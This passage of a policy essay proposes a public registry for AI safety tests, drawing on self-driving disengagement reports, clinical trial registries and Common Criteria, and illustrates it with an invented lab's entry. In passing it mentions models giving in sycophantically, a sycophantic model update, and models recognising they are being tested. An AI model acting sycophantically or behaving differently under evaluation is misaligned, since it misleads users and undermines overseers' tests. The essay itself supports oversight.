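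An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of road can affect disengagement counts. Suppose two companies use identical systems, which disengage once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles on highways. Each company drives 100,000 miles. The first does 90% of its driving downtown and can expect 90 + 0.5 = 90.5 disengagements. The second does 10% downtown and can expect 10 + 4.5 = 14.5. The first company would report about six times as many disengagements as the second. Even if its system disengaged half as often on every road, it would still report about three times as many.

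*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* reports that California has since adopted rules that require more safety-related reporting than the old disengagement reports did. Reporting more kinds of events should give a fuller picture of each company, but readers won't be able to compare companies unless they also know how far the vehicles drove and under what conditions.

### The argument over early metrics

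Developers object that a mandatory metric can mislead the public and reward the wrong conduct. A test driver who isn't sure the car has noticed a cyclist should take over at once, but if that counts as a disengagement, it makes the company's figures worse. A company that cared about its ranking could tell its drivers to wait a little longer. It could also test only on easy roads in California and do the difficult testing elsewhere, where the old reports wouldn't cover it.

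NHTSA accepted part of this argument. In the AV STEP proposal, it said the data, methods and metrics needed for performance standards did not yet exist. For some subjects, the proposal would have let each applicant propose its own measures. That would have avoided forcing a bad metric on everyone, but it would also have made the results hard to compare. In its comments on the proposal, Auto Innovators (2025) asked for simpler reporting and for data focused on the most important open safety questions. The trade body had also argued for keeping the voluntary self-assessments, which it called a tool for presenting information to NHTSA and the public.

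Critics of voluntary disclosure reply that it allows no comparison. California's figures were crude, but every company had to report the same type of event, so outsiders could analyse them and find the flaws. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used the figures to model the reliability of automated vehicles. In the two years to November 2019, 34 manufacturers reported disengagements. Nobody could do a similar analysis with the self-assessments, which need not contain any numbers.

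The developers are right that nobody should rank companies by raw disengagement rates, but that is a reason to publish the test conditions along with the rate, not to leave disclosure to companies. In the hypothetical above, separate figures for downtown streets and highways would show that the two systems were equally good. Readers would also need to know when drivers were supposed to take over, because road type wouldn't reveal whether one company's drivers were more cautious.

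Crashes are harder to redefine than disengagements. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, so it evidently has the power to require disclosure. By January 2025 it had received hundreds of reports, many of which led to follow-up reviews. But these reports arrive only after a crash, which is why NHTSA had wanted AV STEP to give it evidence earlier.

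Cautious test drivers can make an automated vehicle look worse by taking control more often, and careful AI safety testing could have a similar effect. If regulators ranked AI developers by the number of successful jailbreaks their testers found, a developer that hired better testers and gave them more time would probably rank worse.

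## What a registry entry for AI safety testing would contain

Researchers have proposed several registries and reporting forms for AI, but none would give the public a complete list of the safety tests a developer ran. The registries mostly record which models exist. The forms describe tests in detail, but only tests that someone chose to publish. A useful entry would need parts of both, along with some rules from medicine, chemicals and computer security.

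### Proposals that register models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly made the earliest of these proposals in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They wanted governments to register generative models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would tell a government office, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. They complained that only the companies knew "what safety tests they are performing", but didn't include those tests among the required disclosures.

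*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more detailed design. A developer would register a model before public release if it crossed any of several thresholds. One is 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on high-risk subjects such as biological weapons or hacking, or shown to make such work easier.

Under this design, developers would have to describe the evaluations they had conducted and report the results, including successful attempts to get around safety measures. Where possible, they would give the result for each question. But McKernon and colleagues advise against requiring any particular evaluation, because they consider the available ones too immature, so a developer that had run no tests would have nothing to report. The public could look up whether a model is registered but would not see any of the testing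 information.

### Proposals that describe tests

In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Hill proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", modelled on the clinical trials registry. Organisations would register new AI products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects before release, which they could do through small pilots or simulations. High-risk systems would also have to meet safety thresholds before deployment. This makes the scheme more like a licence than like ClinicalTrials.gov, which doesn't decide whether a drug can be sold. Hill's one-page abstract doesn't list what an entry would contain.

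*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist that covers which version the testers examined, which parts of the system they excluded, and how much access, time and computing power they had. It also includes how the company chose and paid the testers, whether they signed non-disclosure agreements, and what changes would make the result obsolete. Testers could publish this information separately or as part of a model report.

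Few reports have contained much of this information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0, 1 or 2 points. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers examined and 1.15 on methods, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on the integrity of the process, which includes pay and conflicts of interest. Only three gave any details on integrity, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide human baseline scores, not the testers. None of the 20 stated what would make its results obsolete. The scale is coarse and many of the reports are now old, but the low scores would probably remain low under stricter grading.

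Conference organisers could demand similar information. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Any paper claiming that a frontier model is safe enough would have to list each such claim and attach a scope statement identifying the version tested, the test environment, the components in use (such as monitoring or human review) and the remaining uncertainty.

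They illustrate this with an invented paper, which claims that a model stays below a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on a set of 2,400 prompts. The scope statement shows that the testers switched the safeguards off, which is reassuring. But the claim looks much weaker once a reader also learns that the testers gave the model no examples or agent tools, didn't estimate how often the model grading the answers was wrong, and didn't control for whether the tested model had recognised the test.

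The rule would cover only papers submitted to the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the prestige of peer review and submit their most significant technical work. That may be true of developers' research, but OpenAI and Anthropic justify releases in model reports on their own websites, and no conference reviews those reports.

| Proposal | What it records | Who could read it | Does it require tests? |
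|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Models | The government | No |
| McKernon and colleagues | Models, with the results of any tests | The government, though anyone could check that a model is registered | No |
| Hill | Products and major updates, with assessments of their effects | Not specified | Yes |
| Staufer and colleagues | Tests | Readers of the published report | No |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Safety claims in conference papers | The public, or a confidential panel for sensitive material | No, but a claim without reviewable evidence can't support a release |

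### Exclusions in computer security certificates

Computer security has a longer tradition of stating exactly what a test covered. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems, the vendor writes a document called a security target. It specifies the product, version and configuration, the threats the product should withstand, and the conditions in which customers are supposed to use it. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate. Anyone can read the security target and a report on the evaluation online. These documents often list features the laboratory did not examine.

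The conditions stated with a certificate can matter more than the certificate itself. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 under requirements that assumed a well-managed community of users with no hostile intent. That assumption is plainly false for a computer connected to the internet, but a customer would have had to read the documents to learn that the certificate depended on it.

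Under the scheme, the vendor decides which parts of the product the evaluation covers and can leave out the riskiest features. An AI registry that copied the method unchanged would have the same weakness. A fixed list of risks, written by someone other than the developer, would limit this.

### Ten fields

An entry for one model could contain ten fields, most of which already exist in some other scheme. Fixing the plan before the test is also gaining support within AI research. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for registering and reporting AI evaluations, asks for a time-stamped plan, according to Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*. That document is a pitch for funding to build a tool that would make such plans checkable. It adds that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends registering protocols before the results are known, and that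 a draft from the US standards agency NIST compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

| Field | What the developer enters | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version tested and the version released | Common Criteria; Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off in each test | STREAM |
| Risks | Every risk on a fixed list, marked tested, or untested with a reason | REACH, the EU chemicals law |
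| Method | The tasks, the elicitation effort, the number of runs and the baseline | STREAM |
| Deciding result | The result that would change the developer's conclusion, fixed in advance | Clinical trial registries; Carro and colleagues |
| Tester | Who ran the test, with what access, time, pay and right to publish | Staufer and colleagues |
| All tests begun | Every registered test, including abandoned ones | EU food law; clinical trial registries |
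| Results | The result of each test, or the date when it is due | ClinicalTrials.gov |
| Redactions | What the developer withheld, and who has seen the full text | STREAM; Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Later changes | Changes to the model or its uses since the tests | Staufer and colleagues; McKernon and colleagues |

An entry should say who paid the tester, because developers often choose and pay the people who check their models. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, from Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund instead. The entry would then name the fund as the payer, giving readers one less reason to doubt the result.

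### A fictional entry before and after testing

Example Labs, its model Sample-3 and all the figures below are invented. The fixed list in this example has only four risks. Example Labs registers its plan on April 5, 2027, and releases the model on May 17. By July 1 the entry has changed considerably.

| Field | April 5, before testing | July 1, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Checkpoint 0402, saved on April 2 | Testers used checkpoint 0402. Users received checkpoint 0509, which had five more weeks of training |
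| Safeguards | Refusal training removed and filters off in all tests | Filters on in the hacking test, otherwise as planned |
| Risks | Biological weapons, hacking and sycophancy: to test. Loss of control: untested, because the model can't operate a computer | Three risks tested. The reason for not testing loss of control no longer applies |
| Method, for the main biology test | 200 open questions, five attempts each, with web search and 30 hours of prompt design. Baseline: 20 biologists | 180 questions, after staff dropped 20 with faulty answers, and 12 hours of prompt design. The biologists averaged 41% |
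| Deciding result | An average of 50% or more on the main biology test | Unchanged |
| Tester | Company staff, except for hacking. An outside firm has 20 working days for that test, a fixed fee and the right to publish | The firm had six working days, and the company could veto its report |
| All tests begun | Four: biology questions, a biology trial with 40 volunteers, simulated network attacks, and 25-turn conversations testing for sycophancy | Five. The trial stopped after 17 volunteers. Staff added a shorter biology test on April 29, after seeing the score on the main one |
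| Results | All due on May 17 | Main biology test: 44%. Shorter biology test: 36%. Network attacks: 3 of 12 succeeded. Sycophancy: the model gave in in 18% of conversations. Volunteer trial: nothing posted, 45 days overdue |
| Redactions | Biology questions withheld. A government institute will read them | The institute confirmed that it had read the questions and answers, but it did not check the grading |
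| Later changes | None | The company gave the model a web browser on June 14 |

Example Labs could write a report on its model Sample-3 in which every sentence was true, and many readers would find it reassuring. The company could state that Sample-3 scored 36% on a biology test, below the company's 50% threshold, that an independent firm tested the model's hacking skills, and that staff tested it for sycophancy over long conversations.

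Readers of the registry would also see the higher biology score. They would learn that the company chose the 50% threshold for the main test and later applied it to a shorter one, which staff had added after seeing the first result. The main test's score of 44% is also below the threshold, but not by much. For 180 questions, the standard error is at most √(0.44 × 0.56/180), or about 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval could run from 37% to 51%. The staff had also spent less than half of the planned 30 hours on prompts, and the model might well have exceeded the threshold if they had used the full time.

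The entry also gives readers a reason to put less weight on the outside test, because six days of testing with the filters on is a poor basis for judging what the model could do without them. The volunteer trial might have given stronger evidence than either set of questions, but nobody outside the company knows what the first 17 people achieved.

The web browser is a different problem. The company had a sensible reason in April for not testing loss of control, but by June that reason was no longer true. The original model report didn't mention the risk, so its readers wouldn't have known to look for the change.

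The entry gives outsiders specific questions to ask and a date by which the company must give them a result. It doesn't prove that Example Labs did anything wrong, because test questions sometimes turn out to be faulty, trials sometimes run out of time, and companies often test a model before they finish training it. It also doesn't show whether the biology questions were any good.

### Which models and tests to register

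By Jared Kaplan's account of their training, most Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below McKernon and colleagues' main threshold, as they do below California's. Some might have crossed one of the others, such as 10^14 tokens (word fragments) of training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues add a criterion that doesn't depend on size, covering any paper that reports an evaluation of certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the result. That works for a conference but would work badly in a law, because a developer could avoid it by not testing for those capabilities. A registry could instead cover every general-purpose model that a large developer releases to the public, and add smaller developers when their models cross a threshold for computing power or capability.

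Deciding which tests need an entry is harder, because a developer may produce thousands of automated scores. One answer is to register test designs instead of individual runs, so that a benchmark run on 50 checkpoints gets one entry with 50 results. Another is to cover only the tests that inform a decision. UK AISI reports that INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises testers with limited resources to work out first what decision a test will inform. Under this second approach, the developer would have to register any test it planned to use in a release decision, show to a regulator or cite in public. Staff could still run informal experiments, but the company couldn't later cite them as evidence of safety.

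Under this rule, a developer could still run a test informally and register it as new only after getting a good score. When an outside laboratory runs the test, requiring the laboratory to file its own notice, as EU food law does, would prevent most such cases.

### The operator and the deadlines

McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the registry, with little outsourcing, so that officials learn about AI by doing the work. They cite credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as warnings against delegating oversight. A research group could start sooner, and Reuel and colleagues already have a public database of test results with a field for preregistered plans. But a research group couldn't compel a company to file anything. The best arrangement may be the American one for clinical trials, where the National Library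 of Medicine runs the registry and the FDA handles enforcement. The operator would then only need to check that entries are complete and on time, without judging whether a model is safe.

Developers would file the plan before testing begins and the results by the day of release, since most users start relying on a model then. If they abandoned a test, they would post the reason and any partial data by the same day. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Twice a year is too seldom for models that companies replace every two or three months, because a change to the safeguards might not reach the registry until after the model's successor had come out. Developers should report such changes when they make them.

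### Penalties

Hadfield and colleagues propose removing a developer from the registry for inadequate or deceptive disclosures, which would make its model illegal to use. McKernon and colleagues also rely mainly on customers, who would have to check that a model is registered before using it in their business. The threat of removal is powerful, but perhaps too severe for a missing test result, because a hospital that had built its software on the model would have to switch that software off if the developer filed a form late.

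Fines are easier to scale. McKernon and colleagues suggest a percentage of annual turnover but don't specify one. At 1%, a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay $200 million, which is 200 times the maximum fine for violating California's SB 53. That would be excessive for a clerical error, so the law would need small automatic fines for lateness and large ones for hiding a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a gentler sanction that would also work in a registry. If even a confidential panel can't examine the evidence for a claim, authors may mention the claim as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. A registry operator could label such a result "no outside review" and bar the developer from citing it to regulators. This would take almost no effort to enforce, but it would only deter companies that need the result.

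### Confidential fields

Both proposed model registries would keep their contents almost entirely from the public. McKernon and colleagues worry that test results could help people misuse a model. They also note that a private registry would be easier to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny, which is an odd advantage to claim for a tool of accountability. Secrecy may have made sense for a registry that held model designs and training data, but most of the ten fields contain nothing of that sort. As with other disclosures about scope, the version, the tester and the list of tests begun could nearly always be public, while test questions and some elicitation methods could stay with a trusted reviewer.

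The deciding result is harder to register, because a developer may have good reason to keep a threshold secret until after the test. The developer could still prove that it set the threshold beforehand. Before the test, it would publish only a hash of its plan, a short code that changes completely if even one character of the plan changes. When it later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. If the plan were just a whole number from 0 to 100, an outsider could compute all 101 codes and find the right one, so the developer adds a long string of random characters to the plan before computing the hash.

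Hashes alone don't prevent cheating, because a developer could file hashes of ten different plans, run the test and reveal only the plan that suited the result. The registry would therefore have to number every hash and require the developer to reveal the plan behind each one by the due date, at least to the trusted reviewer.

### Cost and box-ticking

Small developers might struggle with the paperwork. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full list of claims for one paper could take several hours. If each test took four hours to enter, a developer that ran ten tests on a model would spend 40 hours, or one working week, on the entries. A company that trains frontier models can spare that time, but it is a real burden for an academic group or a startup. Staufer and colleagues warn that small organisations may have to take the time from the testing itself.

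Small developers could file a shorter form with only the model version, the risk list and any tests they ran. They wouldn't have to test anything. A startup could mark every risk "untested, no staff to do it" and finish in an hour. It might lose customers to a rival that listed more tests, even if its own model was harmless, but that seems fairer than the present situation, where customers have to guess whether either company tested at all.

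A developer could fill in every field with phrases such as "industry-standard methods" and reveal very little, as the voluntary safety assessments of self-driving car companies show. Fields that require a number, a date or a name are harder to answer vaguely, and most of the ten could require one. For untested risks, the registry could list acceptable reasons, as REACH does, and publish how often each developer uses them. Developers could still lie, though a false number is easier to punish than a vague paragraph. Staufer and colleagues accept that disclosed information is hard to verify, and note that other areas deal with fraud through formal checks and occasional legal action.

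A form that is too rigid would cause problems, because a hacking exercise and a trial with volunteers need different descriptions. UK AISI reports that participants in a discussion on evaluation left open the question of how flexible report templates should be. A registry could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring the same scope fields for every test and leaving the method description as free text, with a separate checklist for each kind of test.

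*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry for research experiments, not for developers' release tests, and concludes against it. Its reasons are that writing up negative results takes time and that a failed experiment is weak evidence unless a competent person ran it. Competence matters just as much for a safety test that found nothing, which is why the entry records hours, attempts and tools. But the case for publishing is stronger for safety tests, because a developer that doesn't publish a failed test may mislead millions of users, while a researcher's unpublished experiment may waste a colleague's time.

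### Frequent updates

Developers change their models so often that requiring a full entry for each change would be overwhelming. McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if too much time had passed since the first registration, or if it exceeded the family's most capable version by, for example, 20% in size, training computation, training data or score on a test of dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would register only the new version's name.

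The rule has a loophole if it always compares a new version with the one before it. A developer could raise its training computation by 15% at a time and never file a full entry. After five steps the total would have doubled, since 1.15^5 ≈ 2.01. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would fix this.

A size rule can also miss changes that matter. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed how the model treated people, but there is no reason to think it made the model 20% larger or better at anything dangerous, so a size rule would have required only a name for it.

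Common Criteria offers a better approach. A vendor that changes a certified product analyses how the change affects security. The product can keep its certificate after a minor change, but a major one requires a new evaluation. An AI developer could likewise carry old results over to a new version if it marked them as inherited and gave a reason. OpenAI came close to this in August 2026, when it skipped tests of AI research ability because GPT-5.6 Sol performed much like its July predecessor. A registry would show how many versions had passed since anyone last ran the test. Developers would still judge for themselves which changes were minor, so their reasons would need spot checks.

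### Unsettled methods

Many researchers think AI evaluation is too immature for mandatory standards, and McKernon and colleagues give this as their reason for not requiring any tests. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that comparable transparency reports and outside audits depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't mention, so policymakers can't simply impose all the duties at once.

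Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that differences in the success rates of attacks on models often come from how testers measured success, not from the attacks. This is a strong objection to ranking models by their registered scores, but it is also a reason to record how success was measured. If developers state which tests they used, researchers can compare the methods and see which ones missed problems that appeared later.

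Governments have begun to develop common methods. In July 2026, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) set out shared evaluation guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. A registry could adopt such guidance as it matures, and old entries would still show what testers did before it existed.

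### The incentive to test less

If developers have to declare every test, they may run fewer. A company that suspects its model has a dangerous ability can avoid an embarrassing entry by not testing for that ability. McKernon and colleagues' design makes this especially easy, because it requires developers to share the results of any tests they run but doesn't require them to run any.

Marking a risk as untested encourages a company to test for it only if the mark harms the company. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that publishing a bad result lowers a company's reputation by 100 and publishing a good one raises it by 10. If the company expects a 30% chance of a bad result, running the test lowers its reputation by 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23 on average. A company that cares only about its reputation will therefore test only if an "untested" mark would lower it by more than 23. Companies with more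 reason to expect a bad result need a stronger incentive. If the expected chance is 60%, the mark must lower the company's reputation by more than 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56.

Real companies have other reasons to test. They want to fix problems before users find them, and a lawsuit over a danger they never looked for could cost more than a bad score. These reasons lower the figures above, but probably not to zero for every risk and every company.

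A registry therefore can't replace a duty to test for the most serious risks. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already imposes a general duty to evaluate the most capable models, and a registry could show how each developer had met it. For other risks, the law could give a developer that found a problem a short period to fix it before the result became public, because a company that can delay bad news has less reason to avoid finding it. The registry would list the test as "completed, result due" in the meantime, and would later show whether the developer ran it again after the fix.
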